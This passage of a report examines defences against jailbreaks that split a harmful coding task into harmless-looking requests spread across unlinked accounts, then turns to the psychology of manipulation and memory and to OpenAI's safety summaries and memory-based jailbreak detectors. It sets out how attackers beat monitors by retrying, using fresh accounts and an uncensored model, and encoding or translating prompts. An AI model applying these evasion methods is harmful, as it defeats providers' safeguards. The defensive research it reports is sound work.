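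If honest users also arrive with new accounts, account age doesn't help identify attackers, and stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of matched requests. Real traffic presumably falls between these extremes. The researchers sampled 800 ways of assigning honest requests to accounts. When at most 1% of matched requests could be refused, the median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of results fell between 36% and 91%.

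Retries take away most of the protection that familiar accounts give. An attacker can reword a refused request and send it from another account. If the best combination of wording and account has a chance r of getting a part through, and the attacker can try each part R times, the chance of obtaining all three parts is

[1 − (1 − r)^R]^3.

This is the formula for repeated attempts, applied to each part separately. With r at 50%, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt per part and 91% of the time with five. As R grows, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty unless the monitor always refuses at least one part, which would mean refusing it to honest users too. Even where familiar accounts made defense easy, attack success under a 1% limit on matched denial rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

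The size of this effect depends partly on how the provider counts refusals. If an honest user who is refused sixteen times adds sixteen refusals to the total, a fixed limit allows the monitor to block fewer people as retries increase. In the median case above, sixteen attempts then raise attack success from 80% to 99%. The provider could instead count each honest user once, and only if all their attempts failed. By the paper's formula for that method, a 1% limit would hold attack success at 80% however often the attacker tried, though that is still poor protection.

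Attackers can also learn from refusals. Sun and colleagues told a standard learning program only whether each of its requests got through. In simulations, it typically found a combination of wording and account that succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who kept to one approach. The provider can't learn from these refusals because it never finds out whether it refused an attacker or a student.

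### Which assumptions a provider might escape

The proof covers only tasks whose parts all have harmless uses. It does not apply to someone who searches for a jailbreak by repeatedly rewording an openly harmful request. Few honest users send anything similar, so a monitor that groups similar requests can still work against such searches, as Sabolić and colleagues found.

The provider also benefits if one necessary part has almost no ordinary use, because it can refuse that part to everyone while turning away few ordinary requests. It also helps if attacks share parts, because refusing one part can then disrupt several attacks. When Sun and colleagues assumed that attacks shared 80% of their parts, the matched denial needed to stop them all fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

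The proof also assumes that the monitor either allows or refuses each request. A provider could instead give a vaguer answer that is harder to build on, but the student would get that answer too.

The proof depends most on the assumptions that new accounts are free and unlinkable, and that the answers leave the provider's control. A hypothetical monitor that could see who combines the answers would stop every attack without refusing any honest user, because it would refuse only the request that completes an attack.

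### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on cybersecurity programming tasks. They began with 500 invented tasks and kept those that two commercial models refused outright and that the attacker's own model, a downloadable version of Qwen with its refusals removed, could not complete alone. The attacker's model split each task into parts, sent each part to a commercial service as a separate request, and assembled the answers into a program that had to pass a set of tests. In 91 tasks, every part also matched at least ten harmless requests for the same functionality. These tasks had 365 parts and 11,393 matching requests, which language models had written for harmless settings. The researchers ran the code from each answer to confirm that it did the same job.

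The proof then rotates which request counts as the attacker's without changing anything the monitor can see, so a monitor cannot succeed just by recognizing an attacker's writing style.

One of the ten policies was to use no defense. Two were classifiers that judged single requests, six were monitors that used earlier requests, and the tenth was given exact information about which part each request would supply. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on separate tasks, aiming to refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of background requests. The table gives results for one attempt per part, on tasks similar to those used for setup and on 23 tasks of unfamiliar kinds.

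| Policy | Attacks that succeeded, similar tasks | Matched denial | Attacks that succeeded, unfamiliar tasks | Matched denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Modeled on Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Modeled on Chen and colleagues' monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Compares requests with a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
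| Exact knowledge of parts, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either let nearly all attacks through or refused too many honest users. The policy with exact knowledge shows why. When it kept one record for all accounts, it treated strangers as a single attacker and refused more than a fifth of their matched requests. It refused nobody when it kept a separate record for each account, but then every attacker who used new accounts succeeded. In a test on the unfamiliar tasks with many matched requests, every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed when attackers had one attempt per part, and all of them when attackers had two.

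The table is weaker evidence about the real systems that some of the policies imitate. Four of the monitors relied on a very small language model that received only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests were typically over 6,000 characters long and opened with a background passage, so those 400 characters almost never included the question. The result for exact knowledge is not affected. All the results depend on invented tasks and on the researchers' choices about how honest users share accounts, because there is no public data on how real users share them.

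### TwinGate's two sets of results

TwinGate suited this test because its designers assumed that a provider would have no reliable information about accounts. Sun and colleagues, a partly different team, introduced TwinGate in an April paper, where they also tested it against attackers who adapted. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defense and 9% of the time with TwinGate, or 16% if it reworded every part. An attacker with a complete copy of TwinGate, who could tune each request to avoid a match, succeeded 18% of the time. More attempts did not help, because TwinGate stored each failed attempt and could match later requests to it.

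In the August test, the adapted version of TwinGate received only the first 64 tokens (short pieces of text) of each request, less than 5% of a typical one. After the researchers fixed this and reran the test, the adapted version distinguished requests for attack parts from background traffic fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. But it did no better than guessing at telling an attacker's requests from matched ones, and it still blocked nothing within the limits. Settings that met only the limit on matched denial refused 43–63% of ordinary traffic.

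The difference probably comes largely from the harmless requests. Those in the April test came from general collections of questions and instructions, so few of them probably asked for what the attackers needed. TwinGate's false positive rate of under 0.2% in that test is therefore closer to a background denial rate and gives little idea of how TwinGate would treat the student.

### Checking who is behind an account

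The most direct way to link accounts is to find out who owns them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, such as when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic has not said what share of users will be checked.

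OpenAI uses identity checks to decide who gets its riskier tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift toward verifying users and away from restricting what models can do. The company's Trusted Access for Cyber program offers vetted security specialists a more permissive model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Members who don't comply go back to standard access.

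Checks like these protect the most dangerous capabilities but do little against decomposition, which needs only ordinary answers from ordinary accounts. To link those accounts by identity, a provider would have to check nearly everyone who asks for a login page or a script that sends email.

Even universal identity checks would not reveal who combines the answers. Three people with valid IDs can share their results, and an account holder may be passing on questions from strangers. *KBF* (2026) audited 28 endpoints that resell access to language models. A provider that verified a reseller's identity would learn nothing about the reseller's customers.

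Identity checks also exclude some honest people. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or student cards. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company makes no exceptions. ID Tech Wire reports that privacy advocates worry about AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people. A provider could reduce that risk with privacy-preserving credentials, one of the remedies Sun and colleagues list. In principle, such a credential can prove that its holder has only one account without revealing a name.

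### Making new accounts expensive

A provider that can't link accounts can still limit how many each person opens. In April 2025, Rimjhim Singh reported in Business Standard that OpenAI would give verified organizations access to some of its most advanced models, and that one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. With a single ID, an attacker would need almost five years to verify twenty organizations.

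The same rule can shut out legitimate customers. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described failing the check on their business account after using an ID to verify a personal one. The business had been an OpenAI customer since before ChatGPT existed. The reply was that the customer would probably have to use another ID or wait 90 days.

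Fees and waiting periods work better against long searches than against decomposition. In Sun and colleagues' test on unfamiliar tasks, attackers who used a new account for every request needed three to six accounts on average, which would cost $300 to $600 at $100 per account. Learning what gets past a monitor is more expensive. One learning phase used 2,048 trial requests, which would cost about $205,000 if each needed a new account. But an attacker facing a weak monitor may not need this phase.

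### Controlling what people can do with the answers

A provider can also make the parts of an attack harder to combine. Suppose a security agent runs only inside the provider's sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and can scan only networks that the customer has proved they own. Someone who obtained every part of an attack in that sandbox still could not use it against someone else's network. The provider would also see the parts being combined, which its record of requests does not show.

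Sandboxing works only while the answers stay inside the sandbox. A chatbot's user can copy the text, and most programmers want code they can run on their own machines. Sun and colleagues include restricted tools and sandboxes among the ways to avoid their result, but acknowledge that all of these limit access and that attackers may get around them.

### Keeping records without reading them

Comparing requests over time requires storing them, which many businesses' contracts prevent. Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention of 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*,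 Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention."

Businesses in regulated industries objected to the 30-day data retention rule, and Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 of them. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's staff. Eligible customers can use zero retention for internal applications until the system is ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, but the 30-day rule still applies to everyone else by default.

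OpenAI also keeps logs of most API requests for up to 30 days by default and offers zero retention to customers it approves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which automatically checks related interactions while the text stays in the customer's storage or encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. It can still withdraw zero retention for a specific customer's use of a model to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content.

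These systems suit a company that wants to catch a thief using its credentials or an employee misusing its account. They are weaker if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's flags go to the customer's own staff, although its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover the traffic. OpenAI's signal at least gives OpenAI a basis for acting against the customer. Neither makes it easy to connect parts of an attack spread among several customers, because each customer's text is in separate storage or under separate keys.

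A 30-day limit also means that an attacker who waits five weeks between parts may never have two of them in the record at once. Longer retention would fix this, but providers would hold more of their users' medical, legal and personal questions, including those of people they have no reason to suspect.

### Other providers and downloadable models

Each of these measures covers only one company's service. An attacker can request A from one provider, B from another and C from a third, using a real name and valid ID each time. Each provider would have a complete record of the attacker's activity on its own service, but that record would contain only one harmless question.

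With a downloadable model, there may be no provider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while people use them, and finds that fifteen already have the necessary technology in commercial use. But the ratings assume a commercial provider. On a user's own computer, nobody else keeps a log, and the user can remove the model's refusals, as Sun and colleagues did with their attacker's copy of Qwen. That copy planned the attacks and assembled the results, and the attacker needed the monitored service only because the copy could not complete the tasks alone.

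## Whether remembering manipulation protects people

Giving the model a provider's record, which otherwise stays outside it, relies on the familiar idea that people who remember being fooled are harder to fool again. The argument that resets make a model's values look too fragile relies on the same idea. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, lists among Claude's differences from humans that it "can lack persistent memory."

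Psychological research only partly supports the idea that remembering manipulation protects people. Remembering a warning gives people modest protection that fades over weeks. But many fraud victims pay again, and some kinds of manipulation work through what the target remembers.

### Inoculation and forewarning

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can be made resistant to persuasion much as a vaccine makes them resistant to a disease. In his inoculation theory, people who first see a weak version of an argument, together with its refutation, are better prepared for the strong version. The earliest experiments concerned health, as Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016) note in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*. McGuire wanted to test beliefs that people had never had to defend, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal.

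In one 1961 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis gave students essays about beliefs of this kind. Some essays offered reasons for the belief, while others raised objections and refuted them. Two days later the students read an attack on the belief and rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Agreement averaged about 12.6 without an attack and 6.6 after an attack without a preparatory essay. Students who had read supporting reasons averaged only 7.4, while those who had read refuted objections averaged 10.3.

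A forewarning tells people that someone is about to try to persuade them. It doesn't have to include a counterargument. In a 1965 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears, teenagers heard a talk arguing that teenagers should not drive. Those who learned the topic and the speaker's position ten minutes beforehand changed their minds less than those who had no warning. Inoculation messages usually open with a forewarning.

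Researchers often report the size of such effects as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. According to *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains covered 54 cases. The meta-analysis found that inoculation had an average advantage of d = 0.43 over no message. At that size, the average inoculated person resists better than about two thirds of people who had no preparation.

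The largest recent test of how long the protection lasts comes from Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, who ran five experiments with 11,759 people. They tried three formats:

- A text warned readers about false claims that scientists disagree over global warming. Readers later saw a misleading petition and estimated the share of scientists who agree that humans are causing the warming.
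- In a game called Bad News, players spread invented misinformation on a simulated social network and so learned six common techniques. They then rated the reliability of misleading posts.
- A short video explained how emotional language can mislead. Viewers then tried to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects as d, compared with people who had no inoculation.

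| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost more than 60% of its effect within a month. Some of its initial effect was probably ordinary learning, because readers' estimates rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition, whereas resistance alone would have kept them at 85%. The video's effect seems to have lasted better, but Maertens and colleagues also report that it was no longer statistically significant within two weeks when people had no booster. They count quizzing people on what they learned as a booster, which may explain the difference. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes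 a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with a game. The game's benefits wore off within two months, but lasted three when researchers kept testing the players.

Inoculation might last because people remember the lesson or because they stay motivated to resist. Maertens and colleagues measured both, and memory better predicted lasting protection. Reading the text a second time improved recall three weeks later but had no measurable effect on motivation. A booster video that only reminded people of the threat improved neither recall nor motivation. This fits the view in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* that a sense of threat works like a threshold, so more of it does not necessarily produce more resistance.

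Recall does not fully explain the protection, though. Two of the video boosters improved memory by similar amounts. One reviewed the techniques and had an effect of 0.44 after 29 days. The other repeated the original video and had an effect of 0.25, barely above the 0.23 for people who had no booster.

These experiments also gave participants an unusually helpful memory. Someone they had reason to trust warned them that manipulation was coming, showed them an example and explained what was wrong with it. A person who has just lost money to a swindler has not been taught in this way.

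### Victims who pay again

Fraud investigators have seized records that show how often real victims respond again. In *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, DeLiema and Langton (2021) studied databases of more than 2 million American victims from four organizations that ran scams by mail. The 10,000 people who responded most often each responded between 82 and 562 times.

A later analysis of nearly a million victims, by DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*, estimated the risk of paying again after adjusting for the number of earlier payments. The risk was 9% higher for people in their 70s and 80s than for people in their 50s, and 24% lower for people in their 20s.

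The fraudsters had recorded each victim's name, address, age and number of payments. They probably had a better record of the relationship than many victims did, and they could use it to choose whom to write to next. An attacker who keeps notes on a model that forgets has the same kind of advantage.

The databases can't show how often experience protects people. They list only people who paid at least once, and someone who paid once and threw away every later letter looks the same as someone who never received another. They also don't show what repeat victims remembered. Some of the scams sold the services of supposed psychics, and a customer who has paid a hundred times may remember every payment and believe the predictions came true.

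### Small concessions and repeated claims

Remembering an earlier request can make a person more likely to agree to the next one. In *Compliance without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they made a much larger request, asking the women to let five or six men spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call.

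In a second experiment, a stranger asked people to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request. Among people who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Nearly half agreed if they had earlier signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, even though that request was on a different subject and came from a different person. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favor start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Later studies have generally found smaller effects, and many have found none.

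The language models in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations may have followed a similar pattern, although that experiment does not show that a model forms a view of itself.

Repetition can also make a claim more believable. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. The students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and 20 of them came up every time. Average ratings of the repeated statements rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false. Ratings of the others did not rise.

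In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt Scots wear. The effect is modest, half a point in the 1977 experiment, but it means that a manipulator who returns with the same false claim may benefit from the target's memory of having heard it.

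### People whose memory is failing

If memory protects people, those who are losing it should be easier to deceive. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2012) followed 420 people without dementia, with an average age of 83.5. After taking yearly tests of memory, language and reasoning for an average of 5.5 years, the participants rated their agreement with five statements about susceptibility to scams, such as that they always had to answer the phone, even when they did not know who was calling.

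People whose test scores had fallen faster were more susceptible. A decline one standard deviation faster than average had about the same effect as being five years older. The link remained when Boyle and colleagues excluded everyone with even mild impairment. But the study combined memory with other abilities, so it can't show that forgetting was the cause. It also relied on what people said about themselves, not on whether a scam had fooled them.

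Other studies complicate the picture:

- Among 151 older Canadians, Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, found that fraud victims reported lower cognitive ability than other people. The victims also scored lower on conscientiousness, and they rated their own abilities after the fraud had happened.
- *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* compared 50 older adults with cognitive decline and 51 without. Within the group with decline, those who did better on a general cognitive test were more vulnerable to scams.
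- *Practical judgment in aging* found no significant difference in scam susceptibility between people with normal cognition, people with mild impairment and people who had noticed a decline in themselves. The last group had the worst scores, though.

*Practical judgment in aging* suggests that risk may be highest for people with slight decline, who may still manage their own money without supervision. People with greater decline may have relatives who step in. The relatives' memory and judgment would then protect them, much as a provider's log can protect a model that remembers nothing.

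Human forgetting is also less complete than a model's reset between sessions, which removes any wariness along with the memory. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his hand when he greeted a woman with severe amnesia. Soon afterwards she would not take his hand, although she could not remember the pin. Marcia Johnson and colleagues later told patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that impairs the formation of new memories, that one man was good and another bad. Weeks later the patients usually preferred the man described as good, although they recalled almost nothing about either.

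### How captors used prisoners' memories

During the 1950s, the Chinese government tried to convert prisoners to communism through programs of confession and study. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong who had been through these programs, and described the results in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Interrogators demanded that prisoners confess, then rejected each confession as incomplete. Prisoners went over their lives repeatedly while cellmates pressed them to find more guilt. They came to describe ordinary conversations with other foreigners as espionage. The captors supplied a new interpretation of events that prisoners remembered correctly, so they did not need prisoners to forget what had happened.

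Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed American prisoners returning from the Korean War, described a related method in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). Camp staff started with trivial demands and gradually increased them. They also had prisoners write answers, self-criticisms and accounts of their lives. A prisoner who had written something mildly critical of the United States then had to reconcile that statement with refusing the next request, and the staff had a written record of it.

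Schein concluded that the program had obtained a good deal of collaboration but changed few prisoners' beliefs. At the end of the war, more than 4,000 Americans went home and 21 refused, though most of the 21 eventually left China too. Many of Lifton's Western subjects were confused or guilt-ridden when they arrived in Hong Kong, and a few defended their captors. When he followed up several years later, very few still held the beliefs they had been taught in prison.

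After they left, the former prisoners still remembered what had happened, but they could now talk to people who disagreed with the captors, read other accounts and find a different explanation for what they had done. But Lifton's sample probably makes recovery look easier than it is. The Chinese people he interviewed had chosen to leave for Hong Kong, so he was unlikely to meet anyone whose conversion had lasted.

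### What protective memory requires

Memory can protect a target or help the manipulator, depending on what the target remembers and how they interpret it. Remembering a past deception protects a person only if they recognize it as manipulation, remember where its claims came from, and apply the lesson when the next attempt looks different.

A person who doesn't recognize a scam may remember it only as a reasonable purchase. In interviews for *Mental States*, about 53% of fraud victims said the payment platform had shown them a warning as they paid. Some thought it was a general notice that didn't concern them or a software fault. About 12% asked the scammer about the warning. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 people, so they illustrate the problem better than they measure how common it is.

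Telling people that they were scammed can help protect them from being scammed again. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which the U.S. Postal Inspection Service wrote to older people who had sent money to mail scams. The Service told them that they had paid a scammer, warned them that others might target them, and explained how to spot a fraudulent letter. Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted mail to scammers and checked it for the same people's addresses. One letter cut repeat victimization by 8.6%, and a letter with five follow-up mailings cut it by 22.4%.

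More than three quarters of the problem remained even after the longer campaign. The trial also can't separate the effect of learning about one's own mistake from that of general advice, because every letter contained both. Still, the victims presumably already remembered sending the money, and explaining what it meant changed some of their behavior.

Remembering manipulation would be especially hard for a model that wrote its own notes. It could record a request that it refused as suspicious, but if it believed a false story and helped, its note might describe an ordinary user with an ordinary task. The constitution lists a version of this difficulty among the ways Claude's situation differs from a human employee's, saying that manipulation "can be difficult to detect from within a single conversation."

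People often remember a claim longer than they remember who made it or why they doubted it. Ian Skurnik and colleagues tested this in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005) by telling people, once or three times, that certain health claims were false. Three days later, older adults were more likely to remember a claim as true if they had been told three times, rather than once, that it was false. The repetition had made the claim familiar, but they had forgotten the warning. Later research has not always found that corrections backfire in this way, so the effect is possible but not necessarily typical.

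Cognitive decline may make such errors more common. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, suggest that false memories contribute to older people's poor financial decisions, but describe the evidence on age and fraud as divided. Written notes can prevent this kind of forgetting, but only if they record the source. A later reader would draw different conclusions from "The user is a nurse" than from "The user said they were a nurse while asking about overdoses."

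Swindlers change their stories, so remembering one story protects people only if it makes them suspicious of others. Inoculation, which means refuting arguments before people hear them, transfers to some extent. According to *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, it protects people about as well against different arguments as against the ones refuted.

The closest test with fraud is a field experiment by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), which *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* also describes. Volunteers from a fraud prevention call center phoned past victims and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher who had worked as a telemarketer called them and tried either a mock version of that scam or an entirely different mock scam.

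Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer. People warned about the same scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different scam more often only expressed doubt. But the matching warning lost some of its effect between two and four weeks, and the warning about a different scam did not. A specific warning may work best while people remember the details, and a more general suspicion may last longer. A model's notes would not fade over time, but a note that recorded only the details of one trick might not help against a different one.

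## ChatGPT's safety summaries and stores of past attacks

Developers have tried two kinds of memory to make a model more careful. One keeps notes about a user and gives them to the model in that user's later chats. The other keeps a record of attacks and checks everyone's requests against it. Either kind helps only if it records the danger correctly.

### Notes about a user in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about a user's earlier chats. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others in what OpenAI calls rare, high-risk situations. For example, someone might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they want to hurt a former colleague, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask when a certain office building empties, which looks like an ordinary question without the first chat.

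A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. The description suggests that this model is separate from the one in the conversation. If so, it might detect a false story that the other model missed, though the user's words could mislead it too.

ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond by calming the situation, withholding harmful details or suggesting something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier chats to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI keeps each summary for "a limited time" but has not published how long that is.

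A safety summary is a form of persistent memory, because ChatGPT receives it in later sessions, but it should have no effect on most chats. With ordinary personalization, ChatGPT keeps notes such as that a user is vegetarian or works as a teacher, and uses them often because they can make many later answers more useful.

The summaries don't cover most of the misuse that jailbreak research is about. In May, OpenAI wrote only that it "may explore" similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. None of the nine posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026, on OpenAI's *Safety* page mentions such an extension in its title. Someone who spends a month asking for a pathogen recipe in separate chats may leave a record in OpenAI's logs, but the announced feature would not give the model a summary of those requests.

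### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested the changes on deliberately difficult conversations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The table shows the improvements OpenAI reported. The tests that spanned multiple conversations used GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
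| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the change, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. A 52% improvement could mean that correct responses rose from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to 91%. The starting rate can't have been above about 66%, because a 52% increase from there reaches 100%, so ChatGPT must have given the wrong response in at least a third of the harm-to-others tests before the change. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate was at most 48%.

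The summaries may not account for the whole improvement, since OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully. OpenAI does not describe any test with users who knew about the summaries and tried to avoid triggering one.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average does not show how serious the errors were. On a scale from 1 to 5, every summary could have scored 4 or 5, or about one in six could have scored 1 while the rest scored 5.

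### When a summary is wrong about someone

Suppose a crime novelist asks ChatGPT how a character might poison a relative without attracting attention, and the safety summary leaves out that the question was for a novel. If the novelist asks a week later how much of a medicine would be dangerous for their elderly mother, ChatGPT might withhold the answer or suggest a crisis line. The novelist would have no obvious way to connect this response with the earlier chat, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention any way for users to see or correct a summary.

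A model can also make the opposite mistake and accept "it's for a novel" from someone planning a murder. A careful summary would record the novel as the user's claim, not as a fact.

OpenAI checked whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. This is reassuring for most people, but it is weak evidence about cases like the novelist's. If ChatGPT rarely uses a summary, the average over everyday chats would barely change even if the few people with mistaken summaries got much worse answers.

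Mistakes may soon have more serious consequences for users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarizes an OpenAI post from October 30, reports that when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about giving information that someone could misuse. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. OpenAI planned to start introducing these changes within weeks. The coverage does not make clear whether they use safety summaries, but they would give a record of earlier chats more influence over what a user can do.

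OpenAI also reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, without a breakdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Figures on mistaken warnings would make the referral count easier to interpret.

Safety summaries can help ChatGPT recognize a returning user who has shown signs of danger, but they are less suited to catching a manipulator who may stay calm and use a different pretext each time. Someone with a second account would presumably start without a summary unless OpenAI linked the accounts, which it failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A user could also wait for the summary to expire.

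### Comparing new prompts with remembered attacks

A store of past attacks records how an attack worked rather than who sent it, so it doesn't depend on linking accounts. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models such a store on the immune system, which responds faster to repeat infections.

Their detector remembers a prompt by its hidden state, a list of numbers that a language model computes internally while reading. It has one collection of hidden states from attacks and another from harmless prompts. A new prompt goes through three steps:

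1. The detector computes the prompt's hidden state, h, and finds the most similar states in each collection. It averages the similar attack states into a vector a and the similar harmless states into a vector b.
2. One model drafts a response, and another checks whether the draft helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless. The second model also checks the detector's first judgment. They repeat this until the draft passes.
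3. The detector saves the hidden state and the draft in a short-term store that it does not search. It moves only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples to the long-term store, which makes it harder for mistakes to corrupt later judgments.

The first judgment depends on which average is closer. The detector labels the prompt an attack if

cos(h, a) > cos(h, b),

where cos is a similarity score like the one used to compare embeddings. The detector takes the hidden states from the layer of the model where attacks and harmless prompts differ most.

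Leng and colleagues tested the detector with six attack methods against each of five small models. On average across the methods, it caught 70% of the attacks on Llama 2 7B and 93% of those on Mistral 7B, with the other models in between. The detector reached the 98% given in the abstract only on the easier attacks. Translating a request into Zulu was especially effective against some models. The detector caught only 19% of these attacks with Llama 2, compared with 92% with Mistral.

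These detection rates don't show how many of the missed prompts would have produced a harmful answer. A separate test on Llama 2 shows how much the memory contributed. The table gives the share of attacks caught by comparison with stored states alone, by the two reviewing models alone, and by the complete system. All the reviews in the table used GPT-4o mini.

| Attack method | Memory alone | Review alone | Both |
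|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| AutoDAN, which generates prompts automatically | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR, which rewrites prompts after refusals | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Base64, which encodes the text | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 71% | 70% |

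Leng and colleagues conclude that both parts are indispensable, but on this model the memory added nothing on average. It helped considerably against PAIR but made the system worse at catching encoded requests. The encoded attacks may have resembled harmless prompts in the store, and the resulting label may have misled the reviewers.

In another test, detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the detector could update its store, and stayed about the same when it couldn't. This suggests that the detector learns from experience. But the paper does not specify whether later rounds used new prompts, and a stored prompt is much easier to recognize than a new version of the same attack.

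The effect on harmless requests is less clear. The scores for the six attack methods match what a test containing only attacks would produce, so they don't measure false positives. In tests that did include harmless prompts, Leng and colleagues describe false alarms as rare. The system also delays every user, by around 10 seconds per query according to the paper, although its table of costs appears to show about 3.

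### Writing a rule after a successful attack

Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, store written rules instead of numbers. Each rule describes an attack's form but not its topic, so a rule learned from one harmful request can apply to others.

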